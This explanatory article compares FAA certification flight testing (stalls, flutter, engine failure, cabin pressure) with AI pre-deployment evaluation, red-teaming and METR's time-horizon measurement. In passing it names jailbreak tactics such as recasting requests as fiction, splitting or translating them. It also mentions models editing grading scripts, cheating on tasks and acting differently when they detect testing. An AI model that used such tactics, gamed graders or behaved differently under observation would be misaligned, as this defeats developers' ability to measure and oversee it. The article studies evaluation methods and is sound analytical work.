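# Flight test demonstration and pre-deployment evaluation of AI models

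## What a certification flight test and an AI pre-deployment evaluation are

A certification flight test is a flight in which a manufacturer or an aviation authority checks whether a new aircraft design meets the written safety rules for aircraft of its kind. It is part of type certification, the process by which a regulator approves a design. The approval, called a type certificate, covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design. An AI pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer, sometimes with outside testers, runs on an AI model before releasing it, to measure what the model can do and look for ways it fails. In both cases, people have to generalise from a limited number of trials to years of use by strangers. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI developer usually has no complete list of requirements to meet.

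### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft under Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The company applying for a certificate must show that its aircraft meets the airworthiness requirements in force on the date of its application. If those requirements don't cover a novel design feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

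The applicant and the FAA then agree on a means of compliance for each requirement, which might be a flight test, a ground test, a calculation or an inspection. Under the FAA's order *Type Certification* (2023), which sets out these procedures for agency staff, the certification team should be able to tell beforehand that successfully carrying out the plan would show compliance. The plan for each test should contain a step-by-step procedure with pass/fail criteria, and an FAA engineer or pilot approves it before the test starts.

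Company pilots test-fly the aircraft before the regulator comes on board. Fehrm, Tam and Telesca (2021), in *Bjorn's Corner*, a trade column on airliner development, estimate that this takes about five hundred flights of one to two hours each for a fairly complex aircraft under Part 23, the rules for smaller aeroplanes. By the end, the company has normally flown and passed every test point that it will later fly with the regulator. Throughout, it must keep a record of conformity, showing that the test aircraft matches the design it submitted. The FAA requires this because nobody can determine whether data from an unrepresentative aircraft are valid.

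The company sends its flight test report to the FAA, which reviews it and picks the tests that its own pilots will repeat. If the aircraft looks likely to meet the rules, the FAA issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which lets official certification flight tests begin. It can also refuse, as it did publicly for the Boeing 777-9 in 2021, according to Fehrm and colleagues. After the authorization, FAA pilots or their delegates (people or company units whom the FAA authorizes to make findings on its behalf) fly the aircraft, check the company's figures and add their own judgment of how it handles. Most of this deliberately repeats the company's tests, since the company has already found and fixed what it could. A few tests are too dangerous or too expensive to fly twice, so the company and the regulator often fly those together.

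The law requires these flight tests for two purposes. Under 14 CFR 21.35(b), the applicant must make the flight tests that the FAA finds necessary to determine compliance with the requirements. For most aircraft, the applicant must also make further flights, which should give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and everything fitted to it are reliable and work properly. These must total at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule, *21.A.35 Flight Tests*, has the same purposes and hours.

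Compliance testing ends in a verdict on each requirement. In reliability flying, the crew has no list of faults to rule out and instead operates the aircraft long enough for common faults to have a chance to appear. The rule does not specify a failure rate for "reasonable assurance".

Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the requirements, or that other factors make up for any it doesn't meet. It must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. This second finding is a judgement, and nobody could write a step-by-step procedure for it. The certificate includes the design and the operating limitations, and it lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise ends it.

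### How an AI model reaches release

AI developers have no single counterpart to Part 21 to follow. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, testers usually assemble a set of adversarial prompts, score the model's answers for harmfulness, compare the scores with earlier versions or with set thresholds, and publish the results. They normally test a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights, running inside a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts and scores its output. There is no single agreed scheme for classifying the tests, according to Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, but four kinds cover most of them.

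- Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when it tries. Testers might give it a copy of a server with a known security flaw and count how often it breaks in.
- Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might set a programming task that has no honest solution, leave the grading script open to editing, and record whether the model reports the problem or edits the script.
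- Safeguard tests check the measures that should stop misuse, such as refusal training and classifiers that block dangerous requests. A simple version is to send the model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and count how many it answers.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make the model fail. A red-teamer whose request meets a refusal might rephrase it as fiction, split it into innocent-looking parts or translate it, and carry on until something works.

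The categories overlap. A red-teamer attacking a classifier is also testing a safeguard, and a capability evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance.

The developer then writes a system card, a public document that describes the model and reports the results, and decides whether to release the model. A typical system card contains the same general type of evidence as a flight test report. However, before a certification flight test, someone other than the manufacturer agrees that the planned tests and pass marks will be enough, and a typical system card lacks such a prior agreement.

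Red-teaming is the least standardized of the four. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the results can change significantly with the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Flight test procedures exist largely to remove this kind of variation.

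### Demonstration and failure search

The two procedures address two kinds of question. Testers use a demonstration to show that a stated behaviour holds throughout a range, and a failure search to find at least one failure.

Certifying a large airliner is a clear case of demonstration. Under the eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*, the aeroplane must meet each flight requirement at every appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity within the range for which the applicant wants approval. Jailbreaking an AI model is a clear case of failure search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a technique that subverts a model's safeguards and makes it behave harmfully. A red-teamer who finds one that works has shown that the safeguards can be subverted, however many other attempts failed.

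An aeroplane can be loaded in infinitely many ways and the applicant can fly only a finite number of them, so the rule allows inference. The applicant may use calculations in place of flights if they are as accurate as test results, and it must investigate each probable combination systematically only where it cannot reasonably infer compliance from the combinations it has examined. The inference works because engineers usually know which loadings make a requirement harder to meet. An aeroplane is generally least stable in pitch with its centre of gravity at the rear limit, so a pass there is good evidence about loadings further forward. The combination at which a requirement is hardest to meet is called the critical condition. Testers who identify it correctly can cover a wide range with a few flights, but if they misidentify it, the demonstration covers much less than people think.

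For language models, no one knows how to order prompts from easy to hard so that passing on the hardest implies passing on the rest. Kaur cites work by Broomfield and colleagues in which a model's safe behaviour did not carry over between prompts with the same meaning but different structures. A prompt's similarity to a tested one is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond to it safely.

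What remains is sampling, and Kaur, whose preprint comes from the research lab of a security company, works out how far it goes. Suppose that testers are choosing between two hypotheses: the model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ per prompt, or the rate is half that. They run $n$ prompts and see no harm. The odds on the worse hypothesis should then change by the factor

$$\Lambda_0 = \left[\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right]^n \approx e^{-np/2}$$

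and if exactly one prompt produces harm, by

$$\Lambda_1 = 2\left[\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right]^{n-1}.$$

A factor of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Kaur's figures for the 520 prompts of AdvBench, converted here from bits, are as follows.

| Harm rate under the worse hypothesis | Factor after no harm in 520 prompts | Factor after one harm in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
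| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

For common harms, even a modest test is informative. In the top row, a clean result cuts the odds on the worse hypothesis about fourteenfold. Kaur concludes from cases like this that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. That is true, but less surprising than it sounds, because the worse model would have produced about five failures at this rate, so even one failure counts in the model's favour. In the bottom row, the clean result barely changes the odds, and testers would need roughly 139,000 clean prompts to halve them. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a feasible ceiling, which puts harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000 out of reach for this kind of demonstration.

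A single harmful answer, if reproduced, is also nearly conclusive evidence that the model can produce such output, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out. All of this assumes that the trials are roughly independent. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, and Kaur argues that this would leave testers with less information than the formulas suggest.

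A red-team campaign that finds nothing can still contribute to a demonstration, provided that someone has measured how often it finds flaws that are really there. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers for a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

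*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming cannot substantiate a safety requirement because it fixes no context against which to measure a harm. In defence and other safety-critical work, engineers verify that a system meets its safety specifications and validate that it serves its purpose in its operating environment without unacceptable risk. The paper's criticism seems right when red-teaming finds no problems, but too strong when it does find them. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, its developer learns something even without a full specification.

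Both fields run demonstrations and search for limits and failures. Flight crews search for limits, for example, when they test the absolute minimum speed at which an aeroplane will take off, a test that Fehrm and colleagues call particularly high risk. Aviation software engineers deliberately examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. AI developers run a demonstration whenever they report a refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts. The fields differ in which activity the final decision mainly rests on, since an aircraft applicant cannot get a certificate by reporting that its pilots tried hard to find problems.

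### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

*The Right Stuff for AI*, a 2023 essay by Michael O'Connor, makes the most direct comparison with flight test. O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer, draws three lessons: set standards that include the human operator, test on realistic tasks, and expand the envelope systematically. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, weights and loadings within which an aircraft may fly. Testers begin in the middle of it, where they trust their models most. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short trip around the landing pattern and a landing, and each later flight goes a little further. What they learn sets the limits for ordinary operators. O'Connor would like AI systems to have similar stated limits on where people may use them, and software that enforces those limits or at least warns when a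 system crosses one.

He acknowledges that this is difficult with AI, because the same input can give different outputs and bad behaviour can occur well inside the supposed limits. He leaves open whether the cause is the nature of AI, a lack of instruments or simply a lack of decades of experience. Another problem is that envelope expansion needs axes along which testers can take small steps, as a test pilot does by flying slightly faster or higher. For a model, these might be the length of an unsupervised task or the number of tools it can reach, but nobody has shown that risk rises smoothly along either.

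Microsoft, an AI developer, commissioned a case study from the aviation lawyer Paul Alp. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Alp lists four purposes of aircraft testing: developing the design, verifying that it works and is robust, showing compliance to the regulator, and checking that each aircraft matches its design and is safe to operate. He adds that compliance can also be shown through analysis, inspection, system architecture and earlier findings. A summary by his law firm, Adams & Reese's *Microsoft Publishes Alp's White Paper on "Testing in Aircraft Design and Manufacturing"* (2025), describes him as optimistic about applying the aviation regime to AI. In his account, aviation regulation began light, became highly prescriptive as hazards emerged, and now relies more on performance standards and industry consensus.

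Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on eight such case studies, is less enthusiastic. It concludes that strict pre-deployment regimes like aviation's give strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt, and that they often grew out of well-documented failures. Microsoft finds genome editing and nanoscience interesting parallels for a general-purpose technology because their risks also depend on the application. Microsoft has an interest in that conclusion, since it would have to comply with a strict regime. Its point about applications is fair, though, as airworthiness rules can be specific partly because an airliner's purpose is well known.

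Other comparisons concern aviation software, which has its own certification standard, DO-178C. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that AI regulation lacks numerical thresholds, whereas a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ per hour. Flying could never confirm such a number, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers have to argue from the design that the system meets the limit.

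Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains why a neural network cannot meet the traceability requirement in DO-178C. Under that standard, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and code that doesn't counts against the applicant even if it works. Nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements. Zietsman therefore applies the aviation principles to the documents that tell AI systems what to do, such as system prompts, and checks whether they define success, explain how to check the output and state when they expire. In a sample of 34 such files, none stated an expiry condition. Zietsman created the scoring tool and used AI models to do the rating, and acknowledges that this is circular. Zietsman also concedes that a complete document cannot constrain what a model does, so the proposal complements testing but does not solve the problem of demonstration.

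In their slides *To Certify or Qualify AI*, Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber ask whether aircraft are the right comparison for AI. Regulators certify an aircraft once, and the approval holds as long as the owner maintains the aircraft and makes no major alterations. Pilots have to qualify and then be retested every year, because no one can objectively tell whether a pilot has changed. An examiner can present only a sample of the endless situations a pilot might face, and uses them to assess the pilot's judgement. The slides raise the question of whether a given AI system is a tool or a teammate, and suggest that a hybrid approach may be necessary, but don't elaborate.

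A language model doesn't fit either column well. Its developer can freeze the weights and check that two copies are identical, which no examiner can do with a pilot. But users will put the model in at least as many situations as a pilot meets, so its testers, like the examiner, have to test a sample of them. The examiner also has a long record of how people who handle one emergency in a simulator handle a different one in the air, while no such record exists for a newly trained model.

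## The FAA flight test guide: stalls, flutter, engine failure and system failure

As part of certification flying, test pilots deliberately look for bad behaviour in an aeroplane. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (Advisory Circular 25-7D, 2018) describes how to do this for the class of aeroplane that includes airliners. The guide isn't law, and a manufacturer may propose other methods. The FAA may also demand more evidence if it learns that following the guide would not show compliance with the regulations.

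In one of these searches, testers try to provoke pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. The pilot has to follow a moving target closely by changing pitch and roll. The sequence should be too long and complex to anticipate, because a pilot who knows what is coming may compensate without noticing and mask the fault. At high altitude, testers have used pitch changes of up to about 4 degrees at intervals of 2 to 5 seconds.

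Testers know before the flight where to look for faults and what handling they will accept. Pilots rate the aircraft's handling as satisfactory, adequate, controllable or unsatisfactory, and the lowest acceptable rating depends on the circumstances. In the FAA's example of a tracking task at cruising speed, when everything is working, handling must be satisfactory in the normal flight envelope and at least adequate at its limits. If the equipment that automatically steadies the aircraft has failed, handling may drop to adequate in the normal envelope and to controllable at the limits.

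### How testers build a test point

A test point is one manoeuvre flown under one set of conditions. Testers start with the most critical condition. If weight or balance affects the result, the applicant must present data for the most critical weight and centre of gravity. If altitude affects handling, pilots must test handling at the worst altitude for which the applicant wants approval. The aircraft must match the submitted design in every respect that affects the test.

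No crew can hit every target exactly, since fuel burns off and the air moves. The FAA therefore accepts small deviations.

| Quantity | Accepted deviation or limit |
|---|---|
| Weight, for stall speeds, take-off, climb and minimum control speed | 5% |
| Weight, for stall behaviour and most other handling tests | 10% |
| Centre of gravity | 7% of its total permitted range |
| Airspeed | 3% or 3 knots, whichever is greater |
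| Wind, for take-off and landing data | 10 knots or 11% of the reference stall speed, whichever is lower |

These tolerances are for accidental variation. Testers may not use them to justify planning a flight at an easier weight or to allow for measurement error. If the aircraft only just passes with its centre of gravity slightly inside the limit, they should repeat the test at the limit.

Instruments must be calibrated, and the FAA's test team has to accept them. The standard airspeed systems on most aircraft are not good enough to measure stall speeds, so testers usually fit a separate system.

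Engineers then correct the data to the critical condition, using methods that the FAA has agreed to. Stall speed shows how this works. A wing's lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift it produces for its size and speed, is

$$C_L = \frac{295.37\,nW}{V^2 S}$$

where $W$ is the aircraft's weight in pounds, $V$ its speed in knots, $S$ the wing area in square feet and $n$ the load factor, or lift as a multiple of weight. The coefficient has a maximum, which sets the stall speed. If that maximum is the same at both weights, stall speed varies with the square root of weight. An aircraft that is 5% too light will therefore stall about 2.5% too slowly, for example at 117 knots when the figure at full weight would be 120. Engineers can calculate the higher figure and use that.

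The FAA allows less correction for some measurements. For minimum control speed, it normally accepts corrections only for engine thrust, and these should not exceed 5% without a detailed analysis.

A few test points can represent the whole flight envelope because testers fly them at the critical conditions. Engineers rely on mathematical models, which they have checked against flight data, for conditions between and beyond those points.

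The FAA has come to trust those models more with experience. It used to let applicants extrapolate take-off data to airfields up to 6,000 feet above the test airfield or 3,000 feet below it, and added 2% to the take-off distance for every 1,000 feet beyond that. It dropped these limits once manufacturers had shown that their models predicted performance accurately at high and low airfields. But it still typically limits extrapolation of the underlying engine data to 3,000 feet above the highest altitude tested.

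The FAA generally prefers flight tests, but simulation can sometimes replace them. An applicant may use a simulator if the manoeuvre would be too dangerous to fly even after precautions, or if the conditions are too hard to find, such as a system failure in a strong crosswind. A simulator can also supplement a reasonably broad flight programme or show that a result holds for a range of pilots. Flight data must validate the simulator for the conditions of interest, though not necessarily at the exact test point. The simulation has to be more accurate the closer the aircraft is to failing.

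The FAA has proposed letting computation replace some flights at very high speed. The proposal, in a draft of Change 2 to its *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, concerns vibration and buffeting on externally modified aircraft. Such an aircraft must be flown again to its maximum demonstrated dive speed, well above its normal operating limit, unless the applicant can show that the original approval remains valid. Under the draft, the applicant could show this with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a numerical simulation of the airflow, and would then have to fly only to the maximum operating speed. New designs would still need the full dive tests. The draft has placeholder letters instead of an issue date, so it does not establish that the FAA adopted the change.

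If the CFD program finds no shock waves or separated airflow around the modified aircraft, there may be none, or the program may be unable to detect them. Under the draft's validation procedure, the applicant should therefore also run the program on another configuration that does have them and compare the results with flight or wind tunnel data. Kaur reasons the same way about AI red-team campaigns that find nothing.

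### Stalls

An aeroplane stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too steep and the wing loses lift. Stall tests establish the speeds at which the aircraft stalls, whether a pilot can recover safely, and whether the warning comes early enough for the pilot to prevent the stall.

1. The crew normally loads the aircraft with its centre of gravity at the rear limit, where stall behaviour is usually worst. For measuring stall speeds, they usually use the forward limit, because it gives the highest speeds.
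2. The pilot trims the aircraft, which means setting it to hold its speed without any force on the controls, at 13% to 30% above the expected stall speed.
3. Using only the pitch control, the pilot slows the aircraft by 1 knot per second.
4. The stall warning must begin at least 5 knots or 5% above the speed at which the pilot identifies the stall, whichever is greater.
5. The pilot keeps raising the angle of attack until the aircraft has unmistakably stalled. The nose may drop despite efforts to hold it up, or the buffeting may become severe enough to deter the pilot from going further. On some aircraft, the stall point comes when the pilot has held the control fully back for two seconds, or when a device pushes the nose down.
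6. The pilot recovers by normal use of the controls.

In a stall with the wings level, the aircraft should not roll more than about 20 degrees before it recovers, although the FAA accepts occasional larger rolls if the roll control still works. Pilots also stall the aircraft in a turn with 30 degrees of bank. As it recovers, the bank should not exceed about 60 degrees in the direction of the turn or 30 degrees the other way. These limits rise to 90 and 60 degrees when the pilot slows the aircraft by 3 knots per second, which makes the angle of attack increase faster. Recovery must not depend on exceptional skill or repeated practice by the test pilot in any of these tests.

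The crew repeats the manoeuvre with power on and off, in every configuration approved for normal operation, up to the maximum operating altitude and with the most uneven fuel load allowed. To establish stall speeds, they normally fly four to eight stalls at each critical combination of weight, altitude, balance and configuration. This takes a lot of flying, but the crew can list every test before the flying starts.

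Flight tests don't explore everything beyond the stall. In a deep stall, the angle of attack is so high that recovery may be difficult or impossible. If wind tunnel tests suggest that an aircraft is susceptible, the applicant should show that the pilot would have enough control to recover at the stall angle and sufficiently beyond it. The flight programme therefore depends partly on the wind tunnel, because the crew may have no reason to look for a danger that the tunnel tests didn't reveal.

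### Flutter

Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the air flowing past the aircraft. If the air adds energy faster than damping removes it, the vibration grows and can break the structure. A pilot can enter a stall and recover, but a crew that encounters flutter may lose the aircraft, so testers look for warning signs before flutter begins.

The earliest American flutter requirement, from 1931, was that "no surface shall show any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration". It stated the result regulators wanted but set no test speed or margin. Many current requirements for AI models, such as not assisting with serious harm, have a similar form. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aeroelastic stability requirements* (2024) are much more specific. Without failures, the design must be free from flutter at every approved combination of altitude and speed up to the design dive speed, and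 at speeds up to 15% beyond that. If the design dive speed were 400 knots, for example, the applicant would have to show no flutter up to 460. For new designs, the applicant must also fly flutter tests up to the maximum demonstrated dive speed. These must show a proper margin of damping throughout and no large, rapid loss of damping near that speed.

Engineers cover the extra 15% by analysis rather than in flight, sometimes with the help of wind tunnel models. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) gives guidance on how much damping the calculations should show. Engineers usually plot each mode, or pattern of vibration, on a graph against speed. In one common method, they leave the structure's own damping out of the calculation and assume it is worth 0.03 on the graph's scale. The line for any significant mode should then stay below zero up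 to the design dive speed, which means the air alone damps the vibration. From there to 15% higher, the line may rise above zero but not above 0.03. In that range the air would add energy to the vibration, but the structure could still absorb it.

Automatic controls can also strengthen a vibration if their sensors detect it and the controls respond at the wrong moment. The FAA suggests a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, which means the controls could respond about twice as strongly as intended before the vibration became unstable. It also suggests a separate margin for timing errors.

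Engineers then check their models on the ground by supporting or suspending the complete aircraft, shaking it and measuring how it vibrates. Next, the crew flies the aircraft in configurations chosen using the analysis. At each test speed, the crew excites the vibration modes most likely to combine into flutter by moving the control surfaces, shaking a mass inside the aircraft, or using external aerodynamic devices or turbulence. Sensors record the size and frequency of the vibration and how quickly it dies away. The crew then repeats the test at a higher speed.

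Engineers watch how damping changes as the aircraft approaches the maximum demonstrated dive speed. A clear, gentle trend suggests that damping won't change suddenly at slightly higher speeds. If the trend is unclear, the FAA recommends flying more test points until the engineers are satisfied that there is no sign of an adverse trend.

The criterion for passing is less exact for flutter than for stalls. The FAA guidance does not specify the size of the speed steps, and the FAA deliberately set no minimum level of damping for flight tests. Engineers have to use the test plan and their own judgement to decide what a "proper margin" is for the particular aircraft. Flight tests also have to cover effects that engineers cannot yet analyse well, such as shock effects and buzz, a rapid vibration of the control surfaces.

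### Engine failure

When an engine on one wing fails, the engine on the other wing turns the nose towards the failed engine. The pilot opposes this with the rudder, which becomes less effective as the aircraft slows down. The minimum control speed is the lowest speed at which the pilot can keep control.

Testers first identify the critical engine, which is the worst one to lose. With one outboard engine at maximum power and the opposite one at idle, the pilot keeps the wings level and slows down until it takes full rudder to hold the heading. The pilot then swaps the two engines' settings and repeats the test. The critical engine is the one that was idling in the run where the pilot needed full rudder at the higher speed.

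The crew normally flies the main test at minimum weight because a lighter aircraft is harder to keep straight. The pilot may bank up to 5 degrees towards the working engine, and part of the aircraft's weight then acts sideways and helps to hold the heading, which helps a heavier aircraft more. With the critical engine off and the opposite engine at maximum take-off power, the pilot slows down until full rudder and no more than 5 degrees of bank can only just hold the heading. The force on the rudder pedal may not exceed 150 pounds.

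This gives a speed for steady flight, but a real engine failure is sudden. So the pilot sets maximum power on the outboard engines, steadies the aircraft at the test speed and cuts the fuel to the critical engine. The pilot repeats this at progressively lower speeds, and each time must return to straight flight without straying more than 20 degrees from the original heading or reducing power on the remaining engines. If this test gives a higher minimum speed than the steady-flight test, engineers add the difference to the published figure.

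On a turboprop, the critical failure can be a partial loss of power rather than a completely dead engine. When an engine dies, the propeller may automatically turn its blades edge-on to the air, which reduces its drag. A fuel control fault can instead drop the engine to idle without triggering that system, and the propeller then pulls the aircraft harder to one side than a dead engine would. Where this can happen, the FAA requires testing with the partial failure. An unusually powerful engine also pushes the nose round more strongly, so the published speed has to allow for the highest thrust that could reasonably be expected from a production engine.

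On the ground, the aircraft may not drift more than 30 feet from its path when the engine fails at the minimum ground control speed. Testers must cut the fuel for this test too, because an engine throttled back to idle slows down differently. They must also identify the critical engine again, since on some propeller aircraft it may be on the other side during the take-off roll.

Sometimes the danger of the sudden-failure test outweighs its value. If the minimum control speed is close to the stall speed, suddenly cutting an engine could put the aircraft into a spin. In that case, the FAA accepts a check of controllability at a somewhat higher, more realistic speed.

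### Loss of cabin pressure

Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure as the air in the cabin. It may not exceed 8,000 feet in normal flight. If an aircraft flies above 25,000 feet, its cabin altitude must also stay at or below 15,000 feet after any reasonably probable failure of the pressurisation system.

1. Engineers identify the critical failure among the probable ones. If more than one failure mode counts as probable, the crew should test each of them in flight.
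2. They preferably use an aircraft that leaks as much air as the design permits, and they set the cabin altitude warning to the high end of its tolerance. Otherwise, they may need further tests or analysis.
3. The crew flies level at the maximum operating altitude with the pressurisation working normally.
4. They trigger the failure, put on oxygen masks at once and take no other action until 17 seconds after the warning that cabin altitude has passed 10,000 feet.
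5. They then begin an emergency descent and continue until the aircraft is below 15,000 feet.
6. The aircraft passes if the cabin altitude never exceeds 15,000 feet.

The 17 seconds presumably represent the time a crew needs to understand what has happened. Every other condition is also unfavourable: the aircraft is leaky, the warning is late and the descent starts from as high as possible. Testers can combine unfavourable conditions because they know what makes the result worse. But the test covers only failures that engineers consider probable, so it depends on whether they judged the probabilities correctly.

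### How this differs from red-teaming

AI red-teamers also look for the worst case. If they were testing whether a model will help someone write malicious software, a test point in the style of the flight test guide would specify the pretext, language, conversation length and set of tools with which the model is most likely to comply. Red-teamers can vary all of these, but for a new model they usually don't know which combination is worst.

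Tolerances are also a problem for AI evaluations. An airspeed 2 knots off target is a small deviation because its effect on the aircraft is small and predictable. The results of Broomfield and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt may not be a small deviation. There is also no formula for converting the answer to one prompt into the answer that another prompt would have produced.

The stall tests also end at a defined point, once the pilots have flown every listed combination and the aircraft has met the limits in each. A red-team exercise usually ends when the testers run out of time, money or ideas. A developer could set the hours of attempts in advance, at 500 for example, which would make the results for two models easier to compare but wouldn't show what share of the possible failures the testers had covered. Red-teamers working through a fixed list of harmful requests can tell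 when they have finished the list, but not when they have finished looking for other failures.

A defender of red-teaming could reply that flight tests miss unknown interactions too, and the FAA's own documents support this. The FAA warns that the results of simulating failures in automatic engine controls "may not be entirely predictable", and advises crews to run these simulations at safe heights and speeds, or on the ground where possible. It also describes an aircraft design in which heat from the flamed-out engines caused vapour lock in the fuel feed system, blocking the fuel so that neither engine would restart. An engineer who studied the engines and the fuel system separately could easily have missed this interaction.

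The FAA now recommends that applicants test engine restarts after a loss of normal electrical power, at the maximum operating altitude and with the most troublesome fuel type and temperature. It adds that a failure at a lower altitude might leave the aircraft even lower by the time it recovers, and that applicants should test this too if possible. The worst case may therefore lie inside the flight envelope, where testing only the corners would miss it.

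Flutter rules have a similar history. The FAA once required applicants to consider only single failures, but experience in service convinced it that this was not comprehensive enough for complex aircraft. Applicants must now consider combinations of failures too, except those they can show are extremely improbable. Where the flight controls help to prevent flutter, applicants must assume certain combinations, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, no matter how improbable they calculate them to be. Change 1 to the flight test guide, with pages dated September 2025, adds guidance on stalls close to the ground. A stall of this kind caused a Gulfstream G650 to crash during a take-off test in 2011.

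The reply is right that much of the flight tester's list records earlier surprises and that the next surprise isn't on it, which is one reason for the reliability flying. But the two kinds of search still differ. A discovery about one aircraft is useful for testing others because hot fuel and airflow obey the same physics in all of them. When a red-teamer finds a prompt that defeats a model, the developer can add the prompt to the tests for the next model, but can also train that model to refuse it. A pass then shows that the training worked on that prompt, but gives much less evidence about similar prompts.

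However, the flight tester's advantage depends on the aircraft being familiar. The FAA wrote its guide for a conventional layout, with a distinct wing and fuselage, a tail at the back, and ordinary jet or propeller engines. For anything else, someone has to work out how the unusual features affect the test methods. The crew of a radically new aircraft would know less about its critical conditions, so their position would be closer to the red-teamer's. If successive AI models turned out to share enough weaknesses that one model's failures predicted the next's, red-teamers could start a list of critical conditions. They would still need to show that a model that passed under those conditions would also pass under others.

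## METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Some AI evaluations are much closer to a flight test than red-teaming is. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, gives models a fixed set of tasks and uses a formula to turn the results into a single number. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, this way. It got three numbers, the largest more than twenty times the smallest, and considered none of them robust.

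This number is called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR staff, introduced it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The paper put the best models of early 2025 at around 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

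### What OpenAI provided

METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding harness, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk assessment.

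METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for such work, although developers give it free access to models. But METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The FAA, by contrast, decides for itself whether an aircraft complies.

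### From task results to a time horizon

METR's test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, consists of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR (2026) introduced this version in January, having expanded the suite from 170 tasks, raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed or removed some tasks on which models could easily cheat.

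To find out how long a task takes, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If it has no usable human times, it relies on an estimate. Because the people it hires don't know the project beforehand, a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code would probably be faster.

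METR then connects the model to a harness. Its staff try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose the harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. After this elicitation, they run the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, normally six times per task, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Software flags runs in which the model may have cheated, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

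The last step is to fit a curve to the scores. In a March post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives the formula for the probability $p$ that a model succeeds at a task that takes humans a time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the model's results. If $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. On a graph of success against task length, it is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ is

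$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, according to METR's figures. This implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed 93% of the time on ten-minute tasks and 37% of the time on 30-hour tasks.

These are averages over tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

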